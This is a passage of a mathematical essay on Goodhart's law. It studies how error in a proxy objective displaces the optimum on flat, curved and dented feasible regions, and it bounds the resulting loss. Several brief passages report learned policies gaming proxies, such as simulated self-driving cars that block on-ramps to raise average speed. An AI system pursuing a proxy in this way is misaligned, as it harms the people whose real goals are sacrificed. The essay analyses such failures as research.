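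The simplex method, which solves linear problems by moving from vertex to vertex, can usually supply the edge directions from its final step. But Liu and colleagues warn that the standard calculation may miss some edges at a vertex where more constraints meet than are needed to fix its position, such as the tip of a square-based pyramid. A test that misses the flattest edge overstates the margin.

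Liu and colleagues measure the margin as a distance in the raw weights instead of an angle, following El Balghiti and colleagues, who named it the distance to degeneracy. This distance is the length of g times the sine of the margin, which is 0.01 for the goal (0.01, 1) and 1 for the goal (1, 1). Liu and colleagues use it to decide which data are worth paying for. In one example, a retailer sets prices for each customer from predicted revenues and can improve the predictions by paying for surveys. Under their algorithm, the retailer runs a survey only if the prediction lies close to a wall, because further from the walls a more accurate prediction would probably lead to the same prices.

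### Checking the proxy

A designer usually knows the proxy but has only a rough idea of its error, and so can't apply a test that depends on the goal's edges. The designer can use the proxy's margin instead. If the angle between goal and proxy is smaller than the margin of either, both lie in the same cone and have the same optimum.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a test of this kind for learning systems whose possible policies form a polytope. Their Theorem 1 compares any two options A and B. Suppose the proxy ranks B higher. Then some goal within an angle θ of the proxy ranks A higher if and only if

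(p·B − p·A) / ‖B − A‖ < ‖p‖ sin θ.

The left side is the proxy's gain per unit of distance on a straight walk from A to B. If the walk makes an angle β with p, this gain is ‖p‖ cos β. A goal ranks A above B when it makes an angle of more than 90° with the walk, and to reach such a goal from p we must turn by more than 90° − β. An error of up to θ allows this exactly when 90° − β is less than θ, or equivalently when cos β is less than sin θ. Multiplying by ‖p‖ gives the theorem. (The published statement lets θ run up to 180°, but the formula works only up to 90°. Beyond that the sine falls again, although the set of possible goals keeps growing.)

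Let B be the proxy's optimum and let A be each neighbouring vertex in turn. The theorem then becomes the edge-slope test for the proxy. A neighbouring vertex is better than B under some goal within θ of the proxy exactly when the proxy's margin is less than θ.

For p = (−0.01, 1) on the rectangle, the flattest edge at the optimum (−5, 1) has a slope of 0.01. If the designer knows that the goal lies within half a degree of p, then sin θ is 0.0087, which is less than the slope, so (−5, 1) is optimal for every possible goal. If the error may be as large as 1.15°, sin θ is 0.02, which exceeds the slope, and the test fails. For example, the goal (0.01, 1) is then possible, and its optimum is (5, 1).

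A failed test shows only that the optimum could jump and which edge it would follow; the proxy's choice may still be right. For example, the goal (−0.03, 1) is as far from p as (0.01, 1) is, but in the opposite direction, and it has the same optimum as the proxy. Knowing the edge of a possible jump is often enough for the designer to know what to investigate. Here, the designer needs to find out whether x is slightly good or slightly bad, which a more precise weight on y would not settle.

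### Wide cones

Some polytopes have vertices where every goal tolerates only a small error. Raising the middle of the rectangle's top edge slightly, to (0, 1.05), creates such a vertex. The two new edges rise toward it by 0.01 per unit of x, so its cone runs from (0.01, 1) to (−0.01, 1) and is only 1.15° wide. The goal in the middle of the cone, y alone, has the largest margin, 0.57°. A slightly larger error moves the optimum about 5 units to one side or the other.

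Dadush and Hähnle (2014), in *On the Shadow Simplex method for curved polyhedra*, study polytopes without such blunt vertices. They call a cone τ-wide if it contains a ball of radius τ centred one unit from the origin. A polytope is τ-wide if the cone at every vertex is τ-wide. The centre of each ball is a unit-length objective at least τ from every wall of its cone, so each vertex of a τ-wide polytope is the optimum for at least one objective whose margin has a sine of τ or more.

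For a polygon, the largest possible τ is the sine of half the angle of the narrowest cone. The rectangle's cones are all 90° wide, so τ = 0.71. Adding the ridge lowers τ to 0.01.

Wide cones correspond to sharp corners. Dadush and Hähnle show that any two rays from a vertex into the polytope make an angle of at most π − 2τ radians. The two edges at the ridge meet at this limit, 178.85°. They interpret the condition as "a discrete form of curvature". The normal turns gradually along a curved edge and by at least a fixed amount at every corner of a τ-wide polygon.

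The τ-wide condition is analogous to strong convexity, but it does not limit how far the optimum can jump. Strong convexity limits movement because it requires the normal to turn by a minimum amount per unit of distance along the boundary. The τ-wide condition requires a minimum turn at each vertex, however far apart the vertices are, so stretching the rectangle a hundredfold leaves τ at 0.71 and makes the longest jump a hundred times longer.

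τ does limit the number of jumps. Dadush and Hähnle studied how many steps are needed by a version of the simplex method that gradually changes the objective from one direction to another and moves to a new vertex each time the objective crosses a wall. They prove that on a τ-wide polytope with n attributes, a path of at most (8n/τ)(1 + ln(1/τ)) edges connects any two vertices. This bound is meant for polytopes with many dimensions; for the rectangle it gives about 30, although two edges always suffice. If the same random vector, drawn from a distribution Dadush and Hähnle specify, shifts both objectives, the average number of crossings between them is at most the distance between them divided by τ.

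However, an average over random shifts gives no guarantee for one particular goal. The width of a cone determines the largest margin a goal inside it can have, but the actual goal may lie near a wall. On the rectangle, (0.01, 1) and (1, 1) lie in the same 90° cone, but their margins are 0.57° and 45°. A designer cannot remove the walls by widening the cones, because the cones cover all directions and each one ends where another begins. Among polygons, the equilateral triangle has the largest τ, with three cones of 120° each, but a goal can still lie within half a degree of one of its walls.

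## Boundaries that are partly flat, weakly curved or non-convex

A rectangle has both flat sides and corners, so we can't use it to tell which of the two makes the optimum jump. We can separate them by using a stadium, which has flat sides but no corners, and a lens, which has corners but no flat sides.

### A stadium and a lens

Adding a half-disc of radius 1 to each short end of the earlier rectangle with corners (±5, ±1) gives a region shaped like a running track. Its boundary is smooth, with exactly one outward normal at every point. For an objective u of length one, the optimum is (5, 0) + u if the weight on x is positive and (−5, 0) + u if it is negative.

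Let the goal again be (0.01, 1) and the proxy (−0.01, 1), which are 1.15° apart. The optima are then about (5.01, 1) and (−5.01, 1), so the displacement is 10.02. Rounding the corners has made it slightly larger than the rectangle's 10.

The lens is the earlier overlap of two discs of radius 5, with the discs centred at (0, −4) and (0, 4), so its tips are at (3, 0) and (−3, 0). The same goal and proxy both have their optima on the upper arc, and the displacement is 0.10, as on a full disc of radius 5. The normal cone at the right-hand tip extends 53.1° to either side of the x-axis. A goal of (1, 1), which points at 45°, can therefore turn 8.1° towards the vertical before its optimum leaves the tip. The optimum then moves from the tip along the arc by 0.087 per degree.

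| Region | Flat sides | Corners | Displacement from (0.01, 1) to (−0.01, 1) | Displacement when (1, 1) turns by 1.15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| disc of radius 5 | no | no | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| lens | no | yes | 0.10 | 0 |
| stadium | yes | no | 10.02 | 0.02 |
| rectangle | yes | yes | 10 | 0 |

In every convex region, flat sides cause the jumps, and corners only hold the optimum still. If two points tie for the best value of an objective, every point on the segment between them ties too, so a tie requires a straight segment in the boundary. A region without such segments is called strictly convex. In *Local and Global Uniform Convexity Conditions*, Kerdreux, d'Aspremont and Pokutta (2021) recall the classical result that the support function of a strictly convex region is differentiable everywhere except at zero. The gradient of the support function is the optimum, and the gradient of a differentiable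 convex function is continuous, so the optimum cannot jump as long as the objective stays away from zero.

The proportional bound for strongly convex regions also limits how fast the optimum can move on the lens. *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (2021) contains a short proof of that bound that uses only the enclosing balls, so the boundary need not be smooth. At a tip of the lens, each direction in the normal cone has one such ball, and the proof works with any of them.

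On the stadium, only objectives that point straight up or straight down have tied optima. *Generic identifiability and second-order sufficiency in tame convex optimization* (2009) proves that ties are as rare on any closed and bounded convex region as on a polytope. But even when the optimum is unique, a small misspecification can move it far. The objective (0.01, 1) has a unique optimum on the stadium, yet changing its first component by slightly more than 0.01 can move that optimum to the other end of the flat top edge, just as on the rectangle.

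### A cylinder

With three attributes, a boundary can be curved in one direction and flat in another. Consider a cylinder whose cross-section in x and y is a disc of radius 5 and whose length runs from −5 to 5 in z. The goal is (0, 1, 0.01), which is almost entirely y with a very slight preference for z. Its optimum is (0, 5, 5), on the rim at one end. Three proxies, each 1.15° from this goal, give three different outcomes, depending on the direction of the error:

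- (0.02, 1, 0.01) gives x a small weight. The optimum moves 0.10 around the rim.
- (0, 1, 0.03) overstates the weight on z, and the optimum does not move.
- (0, 1, −0.01) has the wrong sign on z. The optimum jumps 10 units to the other end.

Yang and Yuan (2026), in *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation*, find a similar dependence on direction when the objective is an average estimated from data. Errors along the boundary's normal have no first-order effect on the choice. Errors in each tangent direction contribute to the expected loss in inverse proportion to the curvature in that direction. Their formula requires every principal curvature to be positive. A cylinder has zero curvature along its length, so the corresponding term would be infinite.

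### Many-sided polygons

A polygon with enough sides looks like a disc, but whether it behaves like one depends on the size of the error.

A regular 36-sided polygon inscribed in a circle of radius R has sides 0.174R long and a normal cone 10° wide at each corner. A 1° error in the objective's direction either leaves the polygon's optimum in place or moves it to the next corner, 0.174R away, while on the circle the same error always moves the optimum by 0.0175R. If the objective is equally likely to point in any direction, the polygon's optimum moves one time in ten, so the average displacement is almost the same on both shapes.

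With 3,600 sides, each cone is 0.1° wide and each side is 0.00175R long. A 1° error crosses ten walls of the normal fan, and the ten jumps add up to a displacement of 0.0175R, the same as on the circle. But the effect of a 0.01° error on this polygon is as unpredictable as that of a 1° error on the coarser one. The optimum usually doesn't move, but one time in ten it moves ten times as far as it would on the circle.

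What matters is the ratio of the error θ to the cone width w. An error crosses at most θ/w + 1 walls, and each crossing moves the optimum through an angle w around the circle, so

displacement ≤ R(θ + w),

with both angles in radians. If w is much smaller than θ, the result is nearly the bound for a disc. If w is much larger, the extra term Rw dominates, and making the proxy more accurate hardly improves the guarantee until θ falls below the goal's vertex margin.

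### Weakly curved edges

An edge can also have zero curvature at a point without containing any straight segment. The curve |x|^q + |y|^q = 1 is a circle when q = 2. As q grows, it becomes a rounded square with a flatter top. Near (0, 1), the curve lies below its tangent line by about |x|^q/q. When q > 2, this gap has no x² term, so the curvature at (0, 1) is zero.

Let the goal be y alone, with its optimum at (0, 1), and turn the objective by a small angle θ towards x. Up to scaling, the proxy is x tan θ + y, and its value at a point on the edge is about

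1 + x tan θ − x^q/q.

This is largest where x^(q−1) = tan θ. For small angles tan θ is nearly θ, so

displacement ≈ θ^(1/(q−1)).

| Error | q = 2 | q = 4 | q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.017 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 0.1° | 0.0017 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 0.01° | 0.00017 | 0.056 | 0.38 |

The optimum never jumps on these curves, but for large q its movement is hard to distinguish from a jump. Halving the displacement requires reducing the proxy's error by a factor of 2 on the circle, 8 at q = 4 and 512 at q = 10. As q increases further, the shape approaches a square, and the displacement for any fixed error approaches 1, the distance from the middle of the top side to a corner.

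Yang and Yuan give the exact optimum for such regions. Each coordinate is proportional to the corresponding weight raised to the power 1/(q − 1). At q = 4 this is the cube root, so a weight of 0.0175 gives a coordinate of 0.26.

The weakness is local. At q = 4, a goal of (1, 1) has its optimum on a rounded corner, where a 1° error moves it by only 0.007, less than half as far as on the circle. The formula also works for q between 1 and 2, when the edge at (0, 1) bends more sharply than a circle. With q = 4/3, the displacement there is about θ³, or 0.000005 for a 1° error, so the optimum is almost as steady as at a true corner.

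Uniform convexity extends the power law from these curves to whole regions. In the form that Braun and colleagues use, a region K is uniformly convex with exponent q ≥ 2 if, for some α > 0, any two points x and y in K and any λ between 0 and 1, K contains the ball with

centre λx + (1 − λ)y and radius α λ(1 − λ) ‖x − y‖^q.

Strong convexity is the case q = 2, with α = μ/2. For a larger q, the required ball is much smaller when x and y are close together, so the edge may be flatter. The proof of the displacement bound carries over with the exponent changed. For an objective u of length one with optimum z, every other point w of K satisfies u·(z − w) ≥ α‖z − w‖^q. Scale the goal and the proxy to length one, apply this inequality to each and add the results. With d for the displacement, this gives ‖g − p‖ d ≥ 2α d^q, and since ‖g − p‖ is at most θ,

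d ≤ (θ/(2α))^(1/(q−1)).

Kerdreux and colleagues also show the converse for regions symmetric about the origin, that if the optimum obeys this power law for all directions, the region is uniformly convex with exponent q. They measure distances in a norm adapted to the region, which changes only the constants.

The exponent also affects how fast the Frank–Wolfe method converges. When the gradient stays away from zero, Braun and colleagues bound the remaining gap after t steps by a multiple of 1/t² for q = 4 and of 1/t^1.25 for q = 10. Both bounds shrink more slowly than the one for strongly convex regions, which falls by a fixed fraction at each step.

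Some strictly convex boundaries are so flat near a point that the displacement does not follow any power law in the angular error θ. Yang and Yuan construct a region where the displacement from one optimum is roughly 1/ln(1/θ). Evaluating their formula gives a displacement of 0.31 for an error of 1°, 0.13 for 0.01° and still 0.06 for a millionth of a degree. The proxy's optimum is unique and moves continuously with θ, but no realistic improvement in the proxy would bring it close to the true optimum.

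### Dents

So far every region has been convex. Real sets of options often have dents, because mixing two good designs may give a bad one.

A point inside a dent in K is never optimal for a linear objective. The convex hull of K is the smallest convex region that contains K, and every point of the hull is a weighted average of points of K. As with a polytope and its vertices, no such average can have a higher objective value than the best point of K, so K and its hull have the same support function.

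Suppose we take a bite out of the top of the disc of radius 5, leaving corners at (−3, 4) and (3, 4). The convex hull closes the gap with a straight segment of length 6. The goal (0.01, 1) now has its optimum at (3, 4) and the proxy (−0.01, 1) at (−3, 4), so an error that moved the optimum by 0.10 on the whole disc moves it by 6. The jump is the same whether the bite stops just below the segment or reaches the centre of the disc.

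A dent differs from a real flat side in two ways. At an exact tie, only the two edges of the dent are optimal, since the points between them are not available. Also, an optimiser that improves by small steps may not jump from one edge to the other. If it starts at (−3, 4) with the objective (0.01, 1), it stays there because it would have to go down into the dent before reaching the better point on the other side.

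### Weighted sums of two aims

People often combine two aims by maximising a weighted sum of their scores. Each option has a pair of scores, and these pairs make up the feasible region, whose Pareto optima form the Pareto front. Changing the weights turns the objective. Changing them from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.51 and 0.49 turns it by about 1.15°, the same angle as in the examples above.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, compare the weight to a dial that moves a point along the front at an uneven speed. They tried 16 evenly spaced weights on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a program trades the value of treasure against travel time. The largest gap between neighbouring solutions was 17 times the smallest. When they trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts, aiming for both summary quality and factual faithfulness, the ratio was about 6. Noise contributes to this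 ratio, since each measurement used only 64 prompts. They then estimated the speed and spaced the weights accordingly, which reduced the ratios to 1.45 and about 3.

Their theory assumes a front without dents or flat stretches. Where a front has a dent, no choice of weights selects the options inside it. *ParetoHqD* (2025), which concerns language models trained for several aims at once, describes the extreme case in which the whole front bends inwards and only its two ends can maximise a weighted sum. Suppose the scores a and b satisfy √a + √b = 1. The balanced option scores 0.25 on each aim, while each end scores 1 on one aim and 0 on the other. Changing the weights on a and b from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 moves the optimum from one end to the other.

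It is less clear how common such dents are in practice. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue that fixed weights miss parts of the front when language models learn to be accurate, brief and clear, and they instead adjusted the reward during training. In one comparison on mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% while the average answer shrank from 701 to 619 tokens. In another, accuracy fell slightly. Such gains could also come from better use of training time, so they do not establish that the front has dents. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) directly compares a weighted sum with a method that can reach the inside of a dent, on a task of reducing bias in a model's predictions. The two produced similar fronts, although the weighted sum needed more settings to cover its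 front.

The clearest evidence of jumps comes from L2 regularisation, a weighted sum widely used in training neural networks. It balances low error against small parameters by minimising the network's error plus a weight β times the sum of the squared parameters. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) describes abrupt changes in the best network as β varies. In the case it plots, changing β by less than 0.01 makes the minimum jump across a stretch where the error curve is concave. *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that deep networks jump in this way at the point where they begin to learn, whereas networks with a single hidden layer change continuously.

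*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) analyses why depth matters, using networks whose layers only multiply and add. A single number per layer is enough to show the effect. Suppose the output should be 1 and the network multiplies its input by the same parameter w in each layer. With two layers (one hidden), the total cost is

(1 − w²)² + 2βw².

The best output is w² = 1 − β, which shrinks smoothly to zero as β rises to 1. With three layers, the cost is

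(1 − w³)² + 3βw².

Raising β from 0.39 to 0.40 turns the combined objective by only half a degree, but the best network's output, w³, falls from 0.51, about half the correct output, to 0.

The trade-off between error and penalty explains the difference. Let S be the sum of the squared parameters. With two layers the error is (1 − S/2)², which is convex in S. With three layers it is (1 − (S/3)^1.5)², which is concave near S = 0, so the front has a dent there. The convex hull replaces the dent with a straight segment of slope −0.397, from the useless network (S = 0, error 1) to one with S = 1.89 and error 0.25. The best network jumps from one end of this segment to the other when β passes 0.397.

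Training in small steps may delay the jump, as with the bite in the disc. The network with the larger parameters remains a local minimum until β reaches about 0.47, so training can stay at that network after it is no longer the best choice.

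## When a displaced optimum costs much and when it costs little

An optimum jumps when two distant options are almost equally good, so a long jump may do little harm. In the three-layer example, raising β from 0.39 to 0.40 moves the optimum from a network that gives half the correct output to one that gives none. But at β = 0.39, the weighted sum to be minimized is 0.987 for the first network and 1 for the second. If that sum is the true objective, choosing the second network makes it only about 1% worse.

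When the true and misspecified objectives are linear and differ by a small angle, the displaced optimum is nearly as good as the true one, even if the two are far apart. This may not hold if the region is very large.

### A bound for linear objectives

With z_g and z_p again standing for the two optima and d for the displacement, the loss is g·(z_g − z_p). We can split it into two parts:

loss = (g − p)·(z_g − z_p) + p·(z_g − z_p).

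The second part is never positive, because z_p is the proxy's best option. The first is at most the product of the two lengths. So

loss ≤ ‖g − p‖ d.

Liu gives this proof for predicted costs. It assumes only that each point is optimal for its own objective, so it works on any region, including a nonconvex one.

If both gradients have length one, ‖g − p‖ is at most θ. The displacement cannot exceed the region's diameter, the largest distance between any two of its points. The loss is therefore at most θ times the diameter, however far the optimum jumps.

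On the rectangle with corners (±5, ±1), the goal (0.01, 1) has its optimum at (5, 1) and the proxy (−0.01, 1) has its optimum at (−5, 1). These points are 10 apart, so the bound on the loss is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20. The actual loss is 0.10, since the goal's value is 1.05 at (5, 1) and 0.95 at (−5, 1). The goal ranges from −1.05 to 1.05 over the rectangle, so moving the optimum the full length of the region loses about 5% of that range.

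The loss is half the bound because the proof drops a term, the difference between the proxy's score at its own optimum and its score at the goal's optimum. Here that term is also 0.10, because the two objectives lie equally far from the wall between their cones. When the proxy is just across the wall, the term is almost zero and the loss nearly reaches the bound. For example, the goal (0.02, 1) and the proxy (−0.0001, 1) give a loss of 0.200 against a bound of 0.201.

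### First-order and second-order loss

On a curved boundary the displacement itself shrinks with the angle, so the loss is a product of two small numbers. For a goal of length one, the loss is the depth of the proxy's optimum below the plane that touches the region at the goal's optimum. At a distance s along a boundary of curvature κ, this depth is about ½κs². A small error θ moves the optimum by s = θ/κ, which gives

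loss ≈ θ²/(2κ).

Huang and colleagues prove a version that holds for larger angles too. If every principal curvature is at least λ everywhere on a smooth boundary, then for a goal of length one

loss ≤ (1 − cos θ)/λ.

In the plane, the proof follows the boundary from z_g to z_p. Let φ be the angle through which the normal has turned so far. A further step of length ds lowers the goal by sin φ ds. The normal turns by at least λ ds during that step, so ds is at most dφ/λ. Integrating (sin φ/λ) dφ from 0 to θ gives the bound. With more than two attributes, Huang and colleagues apply the same argument to the curve where the boundary meets a plane containing both optima and the direction g.

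On a disc, the loss equals the bound at every angle. For the disc of radius 5, λ is 0.2, and the usual goal and proxy give a loss of 0.001, a hundredth of the loss on the rectangle. For the ellipse that reaches 10 in x and 1 in y, λ is 0.01, and the bound for a one-degree error is 0.0152. The actual loss from that error is 0.0149 when the goal is y, but only 0.000015 when the goal is x.

The relative advantage of curvature grows as the proxy improves. Changing the weights on x from ±0.01 to ±0.001 makes the angle a tenth as large. The loss then falls from 0.10 to 0.01 on the rectangle and from 0.001 to 0.00001 on the disc. The loss is proportional to the angle on the rectangle (first-order) and to the square of the angle on the disc (second-order).

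In the comparison on the rectangle, the goal and the proxy move towards the wall together. If the goal stays at (0.01, 1) and only the proxy improves, the loss remains 0.10 until the proxy's weight on x becomes positive, then drops to zero. Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, confirm that each crossing on a polytope causes a loss proportional to the error, although the average loss over many smoothly spread objectives is second-order.

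The difference also affects how much data a prediction model needs. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) proves that with n training examples the excess loss falls in proportion to 1/n on a class of curved regions that includes balls and ellipsoids, but it gives only a slower guarantee for regions in general. If an error shrinks like 1/√n, its square shrinks like 1/n.

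Huang and colleagues' bound also has a form for raw weights:

loss ≤ ‖g − p‖²/(2λ‖p‖).

Only the proxy's length appears in the bound's denominator. With ‖g − p‖ = 0.02 and λ = 0.2, the bound is 0.001 for a proxy of length 1 and 0.1 for a proxy of length 0.01.

Weakly curved edges lie between the two cases. On the curve |x|^q + |y|^q = 1, when the goal is to maximize y, a small angular error θ in the objective lowers y by about θ^(q/(q−1))/q. The exponent q/(q−1) is 2 for the circle and approaches 1 as q grows. At q = 10, a one-degree error moves the optimum by 0.64, most of the way to the corner, but lowers y by only 0.001.

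### A goal that bends

These bounds assume that the goal has the same gradient everywhere. In practice, a designer compares the goal and the proxy on familiar options and cannot be sure that the comparison holds elsewhere.

Suppose the goal is

y + 0.01x − 0.1·min(0, x)².

For positive x the last term is zero, so the objective is the same as before. For negative x the last term lowers the objective by 0.1x². This penalty and its slope are both zero at x = 0, so it adds no jump in the objective's value or slope there.

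On the rectangle, the goal's optimum is still (5, 1), where its gradient is (0.01, 1). The proxy (−0.01, 1) is still 1.15° from that gradient and selects (−5, 1). But the goal's value at (−5, 1) has fallen from 0.95 to −1.55, so the loss is now 2.6, which is 13 times the linear bound of 0.20. The proxy's choice is now worse than the centre of the rectangle, where the goal is zero.

On the disc, the proxy's optimum is at x = −0.05, where the extra penalty is only 0.00025. The table lists the losses on regions from the earlier examples.

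| Region | Displacement | Loss with the linear goal | Loss with the bent goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| disc of radius 5 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.00125 |
| disc with a bite out of the top | 6 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| rectangle | 10 | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| stadium | 10.02 | 0.10 | 2.6 |

The angle between the goal's gradient and the proxy's is the same in every row at the goal's optimum, but it varies at the proxy's optimum. There, the goal's gradient is (0.02, 1) on the disc, 1.7° from the proxy's, and (1.01, 1) on the rectangle, 45.9° from the proxy's.

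We can repair the general bound by replacing g with the goal's average gradient along the straight line from z_p to z_g. The proof is otherwise unchanged. Suppose the goal's gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and let g now be its gradient at z_g. The average gradient then differs from g by at most Ld/2, and the bound becomes

loss ≤ ‖g − p‖ d + ½Ld².

The second term depends on the displacement but not directly on the angle, so on the rectangle a better proxy may not remove it. If x has weight ε in the goal and −ε in the proxy, the loss is 10ε + 2.5, which stays above 2.5 however small ε becomes.

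On a strongly convex region the second term does shrink with the angle. The goal's optimum is also the optimum of the linear objective g, because no feasible direction from that point leads uphill. The displacement is therefore still at most θ/μ. If g and p have length one, putting this into the repaired bound gives

loss ≤ θ²(1/μ + L/(2μ²)).

In the example, μ and L are both 0.2, so the loss on the disc is at most 0.003. Curvature in the goal changes the constant, but the loss is still second-order.

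A long displacement can cause a large loss, but it does not always do so. Suppose the penalty applies to positive x instead, making the goal y + 0.01x − 0.1·max(0, x)². Its optimum on the rectangle is (0.05, 1), and the proxy still selects (−5, 1). The displacement is about 5, but the loss is only 0.05 because the goal is nearly linear between the two points. Someone who knows only the gradient at the goal's optimum cannot distinguish the harmless case from the harmful one.

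### Extremal Goodhart

In the first bent example, misspecification becomes extremal Goodhart failure, of the type Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime. The threshold here is x = 0. The chosen point jumps well past it on the rectangle but barely crosses it on the disc.

Testing the proxy on familiar options would not reveal the problem. The correlation between the proxy and the bent goal is 0.999 for options drawn evenly from the right-hand half of the rectangle, but 0.59 for options drawn evenly from the left-hand half.

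The proxy score would not reveal the displacement either. Manheim and Garrabrant describe regimes that change when the proxy takes an extreme value, but here the proxy is 0.95 at the goal's optimum and 1.05 at its own, a difference few people would find suspicious. The chosen option is unusual only in its position, so a check has to compare that position with those of the options on which the designer tested the proxy.

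The same danger arises when the proxy is a model fitted to data. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) identifies it as the key difficulty in using a fixed set of past results to choose designs, because the best designs may lie where the data are sparse, and optimising the model can lead the search there. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, study how often such a model ranks a nearly optimal design below a worse one. Their upper bound on this error rate increases with the average distance between the nearly optimal designs and the data.

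An upper limit on the ranking error can grow without the error itself growing, so Lyu and colleagues also measured the error. They fitted models to the worst 60% of sampled points of the Branin function, a standard test problem with two variables. The ranking error increased with distance from the data under all three training methods they compared. This result agrees with the theory, though it covers only one function.

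Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, report larger failures in simulations. In one, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is low total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with lower commuting time. But after training on speed alone, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely. The penalty for commuting time became 25 times as large as under ordinary driving.

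Their Theorem 5.1 limits how much the goal can suffer when a policy moves away from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Let r be the correlation between goal and proxy under the base policy, and let D measure how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's (D is the square root of the chi-squared divergence). With each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

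gain in the goal ≥ (gain in the proxy − √(1 − r²) D)/r.

The correlation r corresponds to cos θ, so √(1 − r²) is sin θ. The subtracted term is again a product of misspecification and distance. At r = 0.9, a proxy gain of two standard deviations guarantees an improvement in the goal only if D is below 4.6.

The distance between two policies has to account for the situations they lead to as well as their actions. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a simulation of diabetes treatment, in which a policy tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. Its actions are close to the base policy's, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

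These experiments support the link between distance and failure. They do not test whether flat boundaries caused the distance, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not vary the shape of the feasible region.

### Large regions, omitted attributes and irreversible choices

Even with a linear goal, the loss can be severe if the region is long enough. If we stretch the rectangle to run from −500 to 500 in x, the goal (0.01, 1) has value 6 at its own optimum and −4 at the proxy's, which is again worse than the centre. The loss is 10 out of a total range of 12. The angle between goal and proxy is still 1.15°, but x now varies so much that a weight of 0.01 is enough to make it matter more than y. On a disc of any size, the loss from the same angle is only 0.01% of the goal's range.

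*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on selecting options with ever higher proxy scores, where the score is the goal plus a discrepancy. When scores have no practical upper limit, selection remains useful if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the discrepancy. As extreme discrepancies become relatively more common, selection becomes useless and then harmful.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case, which it calls benign, that supports the view that a displaced optimum can be good enough. In this case, the proxy no longer correlates with the goal among the highest-scoring options, yet the goal keeps rising as selection becomes stricter.

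Displacement can also do a lot of damage when the objective omits attributes, because an optimiser may push those attributes down to their minimum. Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions under which the damage grows without limit as an omitted attribute's minimum falls. Roughly, the conditions require that moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or very bad. This holds, for example, when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value than the last but takes at least as many resources.

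Suppose the goal is to maximise −e^(−x) − e^(−y) subject to x + y ≤ 2. This objective rewards both attributes but penalises low values heavily, and its optimum is (1, 1). Maximising a proxy that counts only x pushes y to its lower limit. If that limit is −2, the chosen point moves 4.2 units from the optimum and the loss in the true objective is 6.7. Reducing the limit to −5 doubles the displacement to 8.5 units and raises the loss to 148.

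The loss also depends on whether people can reverse a choice. Suppose that, with the first bent goal, the optimiser moves along the rectangle's top edge from (5, 1) towards (−5, 1), and somebody measures the goal after each unit. The total loss is 0.05 at x = 0, 0.16 at x = −1 and 0.47 at x = −2. An observer who noticed the accelerating decline could stop and go back, avoiding most of the eventual loss of 2.6.

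Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a guarantee for this kind of correction. At regular intervals, a person gives the optimiser a new proxy containing the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Each proxy is reliable only near the current state, so the guarantee assumes that the optimiser stays nearby until the next update. It also assumes that the optimiser does not waste resources. Otherwise, the optimiser could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once.

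A single irreversible decision allows no such updates. If an optimiser computes the proxy's optimum and moves straight from (5, 1) to (−5, 1), nobody can measure the goal at the points in between, so the full loss occurs before the first measurement.

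## Average effects of random errors, and high-dimensional regions

Most goals in the earlier examples lay close to a wall of the normal fan, where a flat side makes errors most harmful. A randomly chosen goal seldom lies there, so averaging over all goal directions removes much of the difference between flat and curved regions, and removes it entirely for the average loss.

### The perimeter identity

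In the plane, let the goal be equally likely to point in any direction, and turn it by a fixed angle θ to get the proxy. Consider one side of a polygon, of length ℓ. The optimum crosses that side if the goal points less than θ short of the side's normal, which happens with probability θ/2π. The side therefore adds ℓθ/2π to the average distance travelled. A short piece of a curved edge contributes in the same way, in proportion to its length. Adding up all the pieces gives, for every convex region,

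mean arc = θ × perimeter / 2π.

A disc of radius 1 has a perimeter of 2π, and a square with the same perimeter has sides of 1.57. A 1° error always moves the disc's optimum by 0.017. On the square, the same error moves the optimum by 1.57 for 4° of the 360° of starting directions (1° for each wall), or one case in 90, and does not move it in the rest. The average displacement is 0.017 on both shapes, but the mean squared displacement, which gives more weight to long moves, is 90 times as large on the square as on the disc.

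### The same average loss for every region

A similar identity for the loss holds with any number of attributes. Let the proxy's weights p be independent draws from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let e be a second, independent set of such draws, and build the goal as

g = cos θ · p + sin θ · e.

The goal's weights are then also independent standard normal draws, and each has a correlation of cos θ with the matching weight in p. With many attributes, the angle between g and p is almost exactly θ.

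At the proxy's optimum z_p, the goal's value is

g·z_p = cos θ (p·z_p) + sin θ (e·z_p).

The product p·z_p is h(p), the best value the proxy can reach. The product e·z_p averages zero, because z_p depends only on p, and e is independent of p. Since g and p have the same distribution, h(g) and h(p) have the same average, W. The goal therefore averages W at its own optimum and W cos θ at the proxy's. An option picked without any knowledge of the goal averages zero, so W is the whole attainable gain, and

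expected loss / attainable gain = 1 − cos θ.

This share is 0.015% at 1°, 1.5% at 10° and 29% at 45°. The first disc and the recommender both had an angle of 45° and lost 29%.

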